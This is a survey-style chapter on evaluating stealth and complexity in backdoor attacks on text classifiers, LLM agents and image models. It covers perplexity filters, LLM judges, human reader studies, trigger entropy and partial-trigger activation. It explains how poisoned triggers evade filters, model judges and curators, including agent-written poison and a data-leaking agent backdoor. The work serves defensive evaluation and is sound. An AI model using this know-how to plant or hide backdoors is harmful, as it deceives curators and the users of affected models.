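Image measures start from the difference between the clean and triggered images, but one sentence can't be subtracted from another. Evaluators therefore score the clean and triggered texts separately and compare the scores, or use a model to compare the two meanings. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) argued that evaluations of text backdoors were ignoring stealth. They proposed one measure of how often a simple filter catches the trigger and another of false activation by part of a trigger. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) released the toolkit OpenBackdoor and proposed three scores for poisoned texts: the change in perplexity, the change in the number of grammar errors, and the similarity in meaning.

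### Perplexity, grammar and similarity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word $w_i$ a probability that depends on the words before it, and for a text of $n$ words

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicted the text about as well as someone guessing each word from 100 equally likely options. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

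Suppose a 19-word film review has a perplexity of 100, and an attacker inserts "cf", a word the model assigns a probability of one in a million. If the other words stay as predictable as before, the perplexity rises to about 158. In a 200-word review, the same insertion raises it only to about 105, because perplexity averages over all the words. A person reading the longer review would find "cf" just as odd.

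The grammar score comes from a rule-based checker that counts errors in the clean and triggered texts. For similarity, a sentence encoder model turns the two texts into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1, or 100 on a percentage scale.

Cui and colleagues computed all three measures for four attacks on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences averaging 19 words each. One of the four, BadNet, is a text version of the patch attack.

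| Attack | What it does to the text | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Inserts a rare word such as "cf" | +413 | +0.74 | 93.0 |
| Addsent | Inserts "I watch this 3D movie" | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| SynBkd | Rewrites to a fixed sentence structure | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| StyleBkd | Rewrites in Biblical style | +228 | −2.61 | 59.4 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that Addsent is the stealthiest of the four because it lowers perplexity and adds almost no grammar errors. This is hard to accept given an example in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025): "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else." A human reader would notice that something is wrong with this sentence. The inserted phrase, "I watch this 3D movie", is grammatical in itself, which may be why a checker finds few errors,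 and a language model can easily predict its words once the phrase has begun.

StyleBkd's score of −2.61 is also odd, because it implies that the clean sentences contained at least that many errors on average. SST-2 stores its text in lower case with spaces before the punctuation, so the checker may have been counting this formatting as errors, some of which disappeared when StyleBkd rewrote the sentences.

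Cui and colleagues use similarity to test whether a triggered text keeps its meaning, not to measure stealth, because they want to rule out attacks that succeed for reasons other than the backdoor. Later papers often list similarity as a stealth measure, but a curator who doesn't have the original text cannot notice that the triggered version differs from it.

### The baseline problem

A perplexity score is hard to interpret without knowing how the model scores ordinary text from the same source. In one 2024 study, benign text scored about 296 on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, and about 52 on AG News, a dataset of news items. A score of 150 would therefore be unusually low for SST-2 but unusually high for AG News. A filter that rejects every text scoring above 200 would remove a large share of the harmless film reviews and might pass nearly all the poisoned news.

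Measuring the change in perplexity from the clean text helps, but the change depends on how high the clean text's perplexity was. Suppose an attacker inserts five words, each with a probability of about one in 30, into a 19-word text with a perplexity of 296. The perplexity falls to about 184 because the new words are more predictable than the rest, even if they interrupt the sentence. In You and Lowd's measurements, Addsent lowered perplexity by 123 on SST-2 but raised it by 30 on AG News, where the inserted phrase was suited to news.

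On the third dataset, which consists of blog posts, Addsent lowered the average perplexity by 21,860. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so the clean posts must have averaged more than 21,860, most likely because the model could hardly predict a few of them. Every attack on this dataset scored between −21,860 and −22,020, so the scores depend almost entirely on those posts rather than on the triggers. The median change, or the average change in the logarithm of perplexity, would be much less sensitive to such outliers.

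Scores from different papers are no easier to compare for text than for images. Cui and colleagues found that StyleBkd raised perplexity on SST-2 by 228. You and Lowd found that it lowered perplexity by 189, though they used the OpenBackdoor implementation of the attack, the same dataset and the same Biblical style. They also label their similarity score "universal sentence encoder", the encoder that Cui and colleagues used, but compute it with a different model.

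Researchers still use these scores for attacks on large language models. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the change in perplexity and in similarity for six attacks across eight datasets. They describe the stealth of two attacks, BadNets and GBTL, as more stable because the scores varied little between datasets. Stability helps an evaluator predict how an attack will score on a new dataset, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, since an attack that raised perplexity by 300 on every dataset would also be stable.

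### Counting the added words

For triggers that an attacker inserts, a much simpler measure is the share of the text that they take up:

$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{E \cdot l(\text{trigger})}{l(\text{text})}$$

Here $l$ is the length in words and $E$ is the number of insertions needed to make the model give the attacker's output. If a three-word trigger must be inserted twice into a 60-word text, the ratio is 2 × 3 / 60 = 0.10. Some evaluators might divide by the length after insertion, which gives 6 / 66 = 0.09, so a report should state which length it uses.

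$E$ matters because an attack may need more than one copy of its trigger to work reliably. Cui and colleagues tested POR, an attack that plants its backdoor in a pre-trained model, on a dataset of hate speech. It succeeded 11% of the time with one trigger per text and 68% with three. The texts average 14 words and most of POR's triggers are single words, so going from one trigger to three raises the ratio from about 0.07 to 0.21. An evaluator who combined the three-trigger success rate with the one-trigger length would make the attack look effective with less added text than it used.

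The ratio also depends heavily on the dataset. Addsent's five words take up 26% of an average SST-2 sentence but only 2% of an average review in IMDB, a dataset of full-length film reviews.

The weakness of this ratio is that it doesn't depend on which words the attacker adds, so "cf mn bb" and "with my friends" score the same. It also doesn't apply to SynBkd or StyleBkd, which rewrite the whole text, so there are no inserted words to count.

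### Removing one word at a time

A filter called ONION uses perplexity to find the word that doesn't belong. It computes the perplexity of the whole text, removes one word, computes it again, and repeats this for every word. The suspicion score of a word is the drop in perplexity when it is gone:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

The filter deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean data. It then passes the remaining text to the classifier. The word "cf" scores about 58 in the 19-word review but about 5 in the 200-word review, a score that an ordinary word could easily match.

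ONION can be run without the trigger or the original text, so it is one of the few measures here that an inspector could use. It works best when the trigger is a single odd word. Removing one word from the trigger phrase "I watch this 3D movie" leaves the text about as predictable as before, so none of the five words stands out. A rewritten sentence may have no odd word to find.

Cui and colleagues found this pattern when they applied ONION to test inputs on SST-2. It reduced BadNet's success rate from 100% to 20.5%, not far from the 12% that remained when they removed every poisoned sample before training. Addsent still succeeded 95.5% of the time, and SynBkd and StyleBkd succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it. The filter also lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 86.8% on a model with no backdoor, presumably because ONION deleted words that the classifier needed.

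They also used ONION to clean the training data. This reduced BadNet's success rate to 30% on SST-2, but the rate stayed at 99% on AG News, where texts are about twice as long. Part of the reason may be that longer texts dilute the trigger.

Yang and colleagues proposed measuring the filter's detection rate, the share of triggered texts in which it finds the trigger. If the trigger has several words, the evaluator must define what counts as finding it. If ONION deletes only "3D" from Addsent's phrase, it has found part of the trigger, but the remaining four words may still activate the backdoor. Reporting both how often the filter flagged any trigger word and how often the attack still worked afterwards is clearer. The detection rate should also be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of clean texts in which the filter flags something.

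The same calculation can be done on source code with a language model trained on code. A code trigger might be a strange variable name or a line that has no effect when the program runs. Programmers invent names freely, so a harmless name can be as unpredictable as a planted one, which makes the false alarm rate on clean code even more important. A name also usually occurs several times, so removing one occurrence leaves the others in place. The evaluator could instead remove all occurrences of a name together, or remove one whole line at a time. Removing whole lines would also work better on a planted line whose individual tokens are all ordinary. These choices can change the detection rate a great deal, so rates for code and prose are not directly comparable.

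### Asking a language model

An evaluator can also ask a language model whether a text looks suspicious. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to score texts from attacks on chat models. A higher "Suspicious Score" means, despite its name, that the text looks more natural. Texts with BadNets triggers scored about 2, and those from two attacks with less obvious triggers scored between 2.5 and 3.7. Texts from AutoBackdoor, in which a language-model agent chooses the trigger and writes the poisoned examples, scored 5.00 in all 24 combinations of task, model and poisoning rate.

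The 24 results are not independent, because the judge rates the poisoned texts, which don't depend on the model later trained on them. The competing attacks' scores are identical across models. An average of 5.00 throughout also suggests that the scores have reached the top of the scale, where they can't distinguish a well-hidden trigger from a perfectly hidden one.

The GPT-4 evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the texts had already passed a similar test by a similar model. Before training, the agent used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each trigger sounded natural, rewrote the awkward examples and discarded those it could not fix. Both models come from the same company, so they may well miss the same flaws.

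In one task, the trigger is the phrase "fast food" and the backdoored model recommends McDonald's. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a detector on this task, it caught nearly all the BadNets prompts, 40–70% of those from the two subtler attacks and only 5–8% of those from AutoBackdoor. It probably could not have done much better, because a question about fast food is ordinary, and a curator would have to compare many examples to notice that the answers all promote one restaurant chain. The low detection rate is good evidence that single prompts look harmless, but much weaker evidence about what someone with the whole dataset would find.

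Before using such a judge in place of human readers, an evaluator would need to give both the same texts without revealing which ones contain a trigger. The evaluator should compare their answers text by text, because a judge could rank three attacks in the same order as people do and still flag different texts for different reasons. A reasonable standard is that the judge agrees with a typical reader about as well as two readers agree with each other.

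The test set should include clean texts, to measure the judge's false alarm rate. It should also include triggers that range from obvious, such as "cf", to subtle, such as a mild change of tone, to check that the score changes with visibility. Rewording the judge's instructions and repeating the run would show how much the score depends on the set-up. If a language model wrote the texts, the judge should come from a different family of models.

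### Seven readers and ten attacks

You and Lowd compared automatic scores with human judgement on SST-2. They recruited seven students at their university, all adult native speakers of English with no other connection to the project, and paid them $18 an hour. The students read texts from ten attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 5%.

Five of the attacks already existed: Addsent, SynBkd and three versions of LLMBkd, which uses a language model to rewrite text in a broad style. The three styles were Biblical, tweet and "Default", a plain paraphrase with no particular style. The other five were versions of AttrBkd, You and Lowd's own attack, which rewrites text with one stylistic attribute taken from one of the existing attacks. For example, the attribute taken from the tweet style was informal language and internet slang. The researchers first had a language model repair the capitals and spacing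 in all the texts, and they checked that it had changed no words.

In the first of three tasks, the students labelled 220 texts as positive, negative or unclear, with 20 from each attack and 20 clean ones. Their majority vote matched the given label on 92.9% of the clean texts, 93.3% to 100% of AttrBkd's, 69.2% of Addsent's and only 17.7% of SynBkd's. All the attacks were supposed to be clean-label, but readers would have rejected most of SynBkd's labels. Because each attack had at most 20 texts, one text changes its percentage by at least five points.

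Next, the students compared 20 clean texts with their triggered versions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each version kept the meaning and the style. SynBkd scored lowest for meaning, at 2.10, and the Biblical LLMBkd scored lowest for style, at 2.19.

In the last task, the students saw 200 poisoned texts and 200 clean ones, without the originals. Each page held 20 texts in random order, ten of them clean and one from each attack, and the students picked out those that stood out as likely poison. You and Lowd define the attack invisibility rate (AIR) as

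$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{poisoned texts missed}}{\text{poisoned texts shown}}$$

The main results count each student's vote separately. The table lists these results alongside the perplexity change and ParaScore, an automatic measure of how well a text paraphrases the original.

| Attack | ParaScore | Change in perplexity | AIR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addsent | 0.939 | −123 | 0.221 | 95.7% |
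| AttrBkd, from Addsent | 0.898 | −307 | 0.721 | 72.0% |
| SynBkd | 0.911 | −197 | 0.379 | 80.6% |
| AttrBkd, from SynBkd | 0.917 | −195 | 0.643 | 99.8% |
| LLMBkd, Biblical | 0.883 | −271 | 0.364 | 99.6% |
| AttrBkd, from Biblical | 0.896 | −257 | 0.450 | 99.7% |
| LLMBkd, Default | 0.913 | −267 | 0.936 | 10.9% |
| AttrBkd, from Default | 0.905 | −290 | 0.764 | 83.3% |
| LLMBkd, tweets | 0.884 | −245 | 0.543 | 95.9% |
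| AttrBkd, from tweets | 0.906 | −143 | 0.643 | 97.3% |

ParaScore ranks Addsent highest, at 0.939, but the students missed only 22.1% of its texts, the lowest AIR of the ten. The tweet version of AttrBkd scored lower on ParaScore, at 0.906, but the students missed 64.3% of its texts. The results differ because ParaScore measures similarity to the original text, and Addsent keeps every word of the original, so its texts stay close to the original by any measure of similarity. In the last task, the students had no original to compare against and saw a sentence with an out-of-place phrase in the middle.

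Across all ten attacks, the rank correlation between ParaScore and AIR is only about 0.09. Without Addsent, the only attack that inserts text instead of rewriting it, the correlation rises to about 0.5. ParaScore may therefore be somewhat useful for comparing rewriting attacks, though nine attacks are too few to be sure. The perplexity change also has a rank correlation of about 0.5 with AIR, and it correctly puts Addsent last. It fails on the Biblical style, which a language model predicts easily but readers notice at once in a film review.

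### How much the invisibility rates can bear

You and Lowd showed 20 texts per attack to seven students, collecting 140 votes for each attack. Votes on the same text are not independent, because readers tend to find the same sentences awkward. The width of the 95% interval around an AIR of 0.643 therefore lies between two extremes. The interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.72 if all the votes were independent, and from 0.43 to 0.85 if the students agreed perfectly, since there would then be in effect only 20 observations.

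The gap between Addsent and the tweet version of AttrBkd is large enough to distinguish from chance, even with the wider intervals. The gap between AttrBkd and LLMBkd in the tweet style (0.643 against 0.543) is too small for that, even if all the votes are independent. The same is true of the Biblical pair.

You and Lowd report that AttrBkd improves invisibility by an average of 15.6 percentage points over the five pairs. Most of this comes from the Addsent pair, where the gain is 50 points, while the other four pairs average 7 points. In the Default pair, AttrBkd is more visible than the Default attack, though the Default attack barely works.

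The researchers also had a stake in the result, because they designed AttrBkd. They chose which attributes to test, wrote the practice examples for the students and defined the measure of success, and each choice could have unintentionally favoured their attack. For example, every one of the 20 pages included a text with "I watch this 3D movie". A student would know the phrase by the third or fourth page, whereas slang takes a different form each time. A curator who saw the phrase once in a thousand texts would have less chance to learn it. An independent team using different attributes, other datasets and fewer poisoned texts per page could find a smaller or larger advantage.

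The result against ParaScore depends much less on the researchers' stake in their new attack, because plain paraphrases gave that attack no advantage. Addsent scored slightly higher than plain paraphrases on ParaScore (0.939 versus 0.913) but far lower on AIR (0.221 versus 0.936).

Readers caught 36% of the tweet-style AttrBkd texts but only 6% of the plain paraphrases, so the attack was still noticeable, though less so than rival attacks.

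### Running a reader test

A test with human readers, like one with images, should resemble the inspection it is meant to simulate. The clean and triggered texts should come from the same source and have the same formatting, or readers may learn to spot a stray capital letter instead of the trigger. If a language model rewrote the triggered texts, the same model should also rewrite some of the clean ones without adding the trigger. Otherwise, a reader who notices machine-written prose will appear to have noticed the trigger. No reader should see both versions of a text, because comparing them would reveal the trigger.

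In You and Lowd's last task, half the texts were poisoned, and two earlier tasks had taught the students what poisoned texts look like. This is a fair test of prepared readers, but most curators have no such preparation and would probably catch fewer poisoned texts. To cover both cases, an evaluator can first test unprepared readers on a set with a small share of poisoned texts, then test a second group after showing it examples.

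An AIR can be high simply because readers hardly flagged anything, so it needs to be compared with the share of clean texts they correctly left unflagged. You and Lowd plot this share for their students and say that an attack blends in fully only when its AIR reaches that level.

Agreement between readers needs a correction for chance. If two readers each flag 10% of the texts at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly by both passing the same text. Cohen's kappa rescales the observed agreement $p_o$ by the agreement expected from chance $p_e$:

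$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If these readers agree on 90% of the texts, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, because they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. Fleiss' kappa works similarly for more than two readers.

The benefit of adding readers also depends on how much they agree. Suppose seven readers each catch about 36% of the poisoned texts. If they all notice the same ones, together they catch no more than one reader would. If they notice texts independently, at least one of them will flag about 95% of the poisoned texts, but a majority will flag only about 21%. The same independent readers and texts could then produce an invisibility rate of 0.05, 0.64 or 0.79, depending on whether a text fails when anyone flags it, when a single given reader flags it or when a majority do. Failing a text on any one flag also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly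 flags 5% of clean texts, seven independent readers would together flag 30% of them.

For a fixed budget, adding more texts usually improves the estimate more than collecting extra votes on the same texts. The interval around the estimate should account for votes being grouped by text, for instance by resampling whole texts with all their votes instead of single votes.

### How many texts to read

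Someone who curates a large dataset can read only a sample of it. If the poisoning rate is $r$ and readers catch a share $c$ of the poisoned texts they see, the chance that they catch none in $n$ random texts is

$$P(\text{none caught}) = (1 - rc)^n$$

If 0.1% of texts are poisoned and readers catch 60% of the poisoned texts they see, the probability that they catch none in a random sample of 1,000 texts is $(1 - 0.001 \times 0.6)^{1000}$, or about 55%. Most of this risk comes from sampling, because there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no poisoned texts for even a perfect reader to catch.

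The table gives the number of random texts that readers must read for a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned text. Its catch rates come from You and Lowd's students, who flagged 78% of the poisoned texts made with Addsent and 36% of those made with the tweet version of AttrBkd.

| Share of poisoned texts caught | At 5% poisoning | At 0.1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | about 3,000 |
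| 78% | 76 | about 3,800 |
| 60% | 99 | about 5,000 |
| 36% | 167 | about 8,400 |

Replacing Addsent with AttrBkd roughly doubles the amount of text a person must read before flagging a poisoned one. Reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.1% multiplies that amount by 50. At 5%, the rate in the student study, a reader would probably flag a poisoned text within an afternoon, even with AttrBkd, the less noticeable attack.

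Readers can flag poisoned texts and still miss the attack. If they read 5,000 texts, of which 0.1% are poisoned, with a 60% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate, they will flag about three poisoned texts and 250 clean ones. If the three poisoned texts share a phrase such as "I watch this 3D movie", a text search will find every other copy in the dataset within seconds. But if the three texts share only a slangy tone, the curator has no string to search for and may not connect them.

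## Measuring how complex a trigger is

A fixed phrase is a simpler trigger than a slangy tone, in the sense that it takes less information to write down. Researchers also use "complex" in other senses, and a trigger can be complex in one sense and simple in another. Four quantities are worth measuring separately:

- the trigger's extent, meaning how many pixels or words it changes
- its information content, in bits
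- the number of conditions that must hold together before the backdoor activates
- the part of the trigger that the trained model actually uses

Extent is the easiest to measure. The evaluator counts the pixels with a nonzero residual in an image, or the words that the attacker inserted or changed in a text. The corner patch has an extent of nine pixels. Saving an image as a JPEG slightly alters nearly every pixel, so the evaluator may need to ignore residuals below a small cut-off.

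A trigger can change many pixels and still take little information to describe. Adding 0.02 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture changes all 1,024 pixels, but this trigger differs from others of its kind only in the amount added. If there are 255 possible amounts, specifying one takes about 8 bits.

### Counting bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If an attacker picks one trigger at random from $N$ possibilities, specifying the choice takes $\log_2 N$ bits. This number depends heavily on what counts as a possibility.

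Suppose the attacker's scheme is to put a 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels in one of a picture's four corners. There are $2^9 = 512$ patterns and four corners, so there are 2,048 possible triggers, or 11 bits. If the pattern could be anywhere in a 32 × 32 picture, there would be 900 positions, giving 18.8 bits. If it had to be in a corner but each pixel could be any of the usual 16.8 million colours, the count would be 218 bits. The same square in the same corner can therefore have a complexity of 11, 19 or 218 bits, so a bit count is meaningless unless the evaluator also states the scheme.

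*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) defines a trigger's entropy as the number of correct yes-or-no guesses that someone who knows the trigger's style would need to determine it. The paper's backdoor comes from a malicious compiler rather than poisoned data. The compiler, which turns a finished model into machine code, adds an exact check for the trigger, so the network itself does not learn to recognize the trigger.

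Their text trigger is a pattern in the spacing of a repeated word, such as "and". They assume that the defender knows the scheme, the largest gap between two "and"s (9) and how many gaps there are (7), and that every gap length is equally likely:

$$E = \log_2(9^7) = \log_2(4{,}782{,}969) \approx 22.2 \text{ bits}$$

They describe the exponent as the number of "and"s, but seven "and"s have only six gaps between them. With six gaps, there would be 531,441 sequences, or 19 bits.

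A tester who tried the 4.8 million sequences one at a time would need about 2.4 million attempts on average to find the right one. At 100 texts per second, trying all of them would take 13 hours. The tester could also test many sequences in one text, because the pattern can start anywhere. A text with 100 gaps contains 94 overlapping sequences of seven, so about 51,000 carefully designed texts could cover every possibility. The researchers say 22 bits is enough against a casual defender, which seems right, but it would not stop a patient defender who knew the scheme.

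Their image trigger occupies a region of 10 × 10 pixels with three colour channels. Each of the 300 values either equals a reference value or doesn't, which gives

$$E = 10 \times 10 \times 3 = 300 \text{ bits}$$

or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Testing many patterns at once hardly helps here. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 46,225 regions of the right size, which would save the tester less than 16 of the 300 bits. Guessing is hopeless even for a tester who knows the scheme. Yet the trigger has a small extent, and it can be almost invisible, because the attacker can build it from changes of a single brightness step.

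### Guessing a trigger and meeting it by chance

The bit count measures how hard the trigger is to find by guessing, not how likely it is to appear in ordinary data. If every sequence of gaps were equally common in ordinary prose, a collection with 50 million "and"s would contain any given sequence about ten times. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their sequence and found no matches.

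This is probably because few people write "and" every few words. If "and" makes up 3% of words and occurs at random, the chance that the seven gaps after a given "and" match a particular sequence is between one in 45 billion and one in 250 billion, depending on the gap lengths. A determined tester may still be able to find a 22-bit trigger that almost never occurs by accident.

Conversely, an attacker who chose the 300 values of the image trigger by tossing a coin could, in principle, get a pattern in which every value equals the reference. Under the scheme, this pattern has 300 bits like any other, even though every patch of overexposed sky would activate it.

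This all-equal pattern also shows why compressed file size is a poor substitute for a bit count. The pattern is so regular that it would compress to a few bytes. That size would help a tester who tries regular patterns first, but it does not depend on how many other patterns the attacker might have chosen. A 1,000-character trigger paragraph might compress to 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, but it has only four bits of entropy if the tester knows that the attacker took it from a list of 16 paragraphs. For small triggers, the file header can also take up more space than the trigger.

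Some papers use "entropy" in a different sense. In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) list average entropy among their measures of stealth for attacks on cameras that record changes in light. They also look at the entropy of the activation values in each frame, which measures how varied the recorded values are, not how many triggers a tester would have to try.

### A limit on what testers can find

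Clifford and colleagues compare a high-entropy trigger to a password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already made this idea mathematically precise in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), using digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

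In one backdoor construction, the model checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. The attacker can slightly alter any input to include a valid signature, and the model then gives the output the attacker chose. The trigger is different for each input, so finding one triggered input doesn't allow a tester to make another.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that when only inputs carrying a valid digital signature trigger the backdoor, a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that the attacker can build the signature check into the model, that the tester has limited computing power and sees only the models' answers, and that nobody can forge the signatures without the key. Someone who could read the model's internals might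 find the check.

Their other main result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. In the Random Fourier Features method, the trainer passes inputs through randomly drawn wave functions and fits only a final layer. A malicious trainer changes only how the random numbers are drawn, using a distribution with a hidden structure. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one, assuming that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. They prove a similar result for simple networks with random hidden weights, under a different hardness assumption.

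Neither theorem covers ordinary data poisoning, in which the model infers the rule from examples. The rule it learns may be much looser than the one the attacker intended.

### Conditions that must hold together

A rule can be made more complex by requiring several things at once, for example that a text contains three particular words in any order. If two words each appear in 1% of texts and are independent, both appear in 0.01% of texts. But related words tend to occur together. If half the texts with one word also contain the other, both appear in 0.5% of texts, so the extra condition only halves the rate of accidental activation. The evaluator should therefore not only count the conditions but also measure how often they all hold in ordinary data.

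Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested triggers of one to five words on three language models that can use tools such as web search. They counted false activations on 5,000 general queries and successes on 1,000 queries with the trigger. The table gives the range of false activations across models and the range of successes across models and subject areas.

| Words in trigger | False activations | Successes with the full trigger |
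|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 94.3–96.6% |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 95.8–97.4% |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 96.7–98.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2–98.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 97.9–98.8% |

Most of the fall in false activations comes from adding a second word to the trigger. The test is too small to distinguish four-word triggers from five-word ones. A rate of 0.1% is only five activations in a single run of 5,000 queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false activations in a million queries.

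The one-word results suggest that the models learned a looser rule than the attacker intended. The trigger words were specialised terms, such as the name of a medicine, which are unlikely to appear in even 1% of general queries, so many of the false activations probably came from queries that didn't contain the word.

These rates are also a poor guide to specialists' queries. People who care for dementia patients will use the trigger words far more often than the general public, so they will activate a backdoor in a medical assistant more often. An evaluator should measure false activations on queries from the people who would use the model. The attacker in this study wants users to activate the backdoor without knowing it, and would count those activations as successes.

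General queries also rarely contain most of a trigger's words without the rest, so the evaluator has to test incomplete triggers directly to find out whether the model requires every word. A five-word trigger has 30 incomplete versions with at least one word, so testing each on 1,000 inputs takes 30,000 runs, which require little compute for a small classifier.

### When part of the trigger is enough

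Yang and colleagues measured activation by incomplete triggers with what they call the false triggered rate (FTR). For a fragment $S$ of the trigger, they insert $S$ into clean texts from outside the target class and count how often the model gives the attacker's output. They then average over $k$ fragments that people might plausibly write:

$$\text{FTR}(S) = \Pr\left[f(x + S) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right] \qquad \text{FTR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{FTR}(S_j)$$

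In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". The table shows how often a clean model and the backdoored model chose the target class after the researchers inserted either the whole sentence or a fragment of it beginning "I have watched this movie".

| Inserted text | Words | Clean model | Backdoored model |
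|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 14 | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| Fragment ending "with my friends" | 8 | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| Fragment ending "last weekend" | 7 | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| Fragment ending "at a nearby cinema" | 9 | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Half of the trigger works almost as well as the whole trigger. The longest fragment works worst, so the result depends on which words are present as well as how many. The average FTR therefore depends on which fragments are tested, and a report should list them.

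Yang and colleagues averaged the FTR over five fragments for each sentence trigger. It was between 55% and 72% on three review datasets, and between 88% and 99% on two toxic-comment datasets. A user who innocently writes something close to the trigger can get an obviously wrong answer, and enough complaints about such answers could expose the backdoor without anyone inspecting the data or the model.

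The FTR covers only texts that contain the fragment, because the researchers inserted it into every test text in case the test set had too few natural examples. To estimate how often users would activate the backdoor by accident, the evaluator has to multiply the FTR by how often users write the fragment. If one review in 10,000 contains "I have watched this movie with my friends", a 94% FTR means about one false activation per 10,600 reviews. The evaluator should also report the clean model's rate, since that model would assign about 7% of the reviews containing the fragment to the target class without a backdoor.

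Poisoned data usually doesn't train a model to require the whole trigger. Every training text that contains part of the sentence also contains the rest and has the attacker's label, so a model that relies on a few of the words fits the data just as well. Yang and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to require three words together, and their training data also included texts with incomplete triggers and correct labels. Its average FTR was between 4% and 10% on the same five datasets. On IMDB it was 8.4%, not far above the clean model's error rate. This supports the explanation, but their attack also trained only the trigger words' representations instead of the whole model, which may have contributed to the difference.

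A loose rule also makes the trigger easier to guess. Suppose an attacker picks five words from a list of 1,000. There are about 8.25 trillion possible sets, or 43 bits. If any two of the five words activate the backdoor, ten of the 499,500 possible pairs work, so a tester who tries a random pair has a one in 49,950 chance of success, or 15.6 bits. The bit count for the attacker's design is therefore an upper limit on how hard the trigger is to guess, and the true difficulty depends on what the model learned.

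### Common words and rare words

A one-word trigger can avoid accidental activation if the word is rare. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) edited a language model's weights to plant a backdoor. With "here" as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 61.3% of test inputs where the trigger had not been added, compared with 2.3% and 2.8% for the rare strings "cf" and "ek". Most of those inputs probably did not happen to contain "here", so the edit seems to have changed the model's behaviour on ordinary text in general. A backdoor learned from poisoned data might not affect ordinary text in the same way.

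Rare words seldom set off a backdoor by accident, but their rarity also makes them easier to filter. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that the fall in perplexity after removing a word depends on how common the word is and how common its two neighbours are as a pair. If an attacker inserts "cf" into "a good film", removing it makes the text much more predictable, because "cf" is extremely rare and its neighbours form a common pair. Removing a word that belongs in the sentence usually leaves an odd pair behind, so perplexity falls less or even rises.

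They flagged the 10% of words in each text whose removal left the lowest perplexity. The flagged words included the rare trigger in 98% to nearly 100% of reviews, but in only about 70% of toxic comments, where unusual swear words can be flagged instead. They counted a sentence trigger as detected if the filter flagged more than half of its words, which happened in at most 1.2% of texts. The method also flags 10% of the words in clean texts, about 23 in an average IMDB review, so it produces many false alarms.

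An attacker can therefore avoid both the rare word that a filter finds and the ordinary sentence that users activate by accident. The attack that required three ordinary words together had a low FTR and a detection rate of no more than 6.7% on any of the five datasets. Measuring the extent of its trigger and the rarity of its words would not have revealed that both rates were low. The evaluator has to test the full trigger, its fragments and ordinary text separately.

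### The part of an image trigger that a model uses

Image models can also ignore much of an elaborate trigger. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, developed a way to find the smallest part of a picture that is enough to produce the model's output. Their method, cognitive distillation, searches for a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a value between 0 (discard) and 1 (keep):

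$$\min_m \; \|f(x) - f(x')\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\,\text{TV}(m) \qquad x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \delta$$

Here $f$ is the model's output before it picks a class, or its internal features, and $x'$ is the picture with the discarded pixels replaced by a random colour $\delta$. The first term keeps the output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third (total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three terms. The sum of the mask's values, $\|m\|_1$, measures how much of the picture the model needs.

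Huang and colleagues applied the method to 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5% of the training set poisoned. On a clean picture, the mask covered much of the main object. For three attacks with small patches or scattered pixels, it picked out the key part of the trigger. The other eight attacks had triggers that covered the whole picture, but their masks were also small, made up of scattered pixels away from the object. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the simplest clue in the trigger that predicts the label, without having to memorise the rest.

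To check this, they kept the part of each whole-picture trigger that the mask marked, about 40% of the picture, and restored the original pixels elsewhere. They trained new models on these reduced triggers and tested them with the full ones. The attacks were almost as successful as before, and three, including WaNet, did slightly better.

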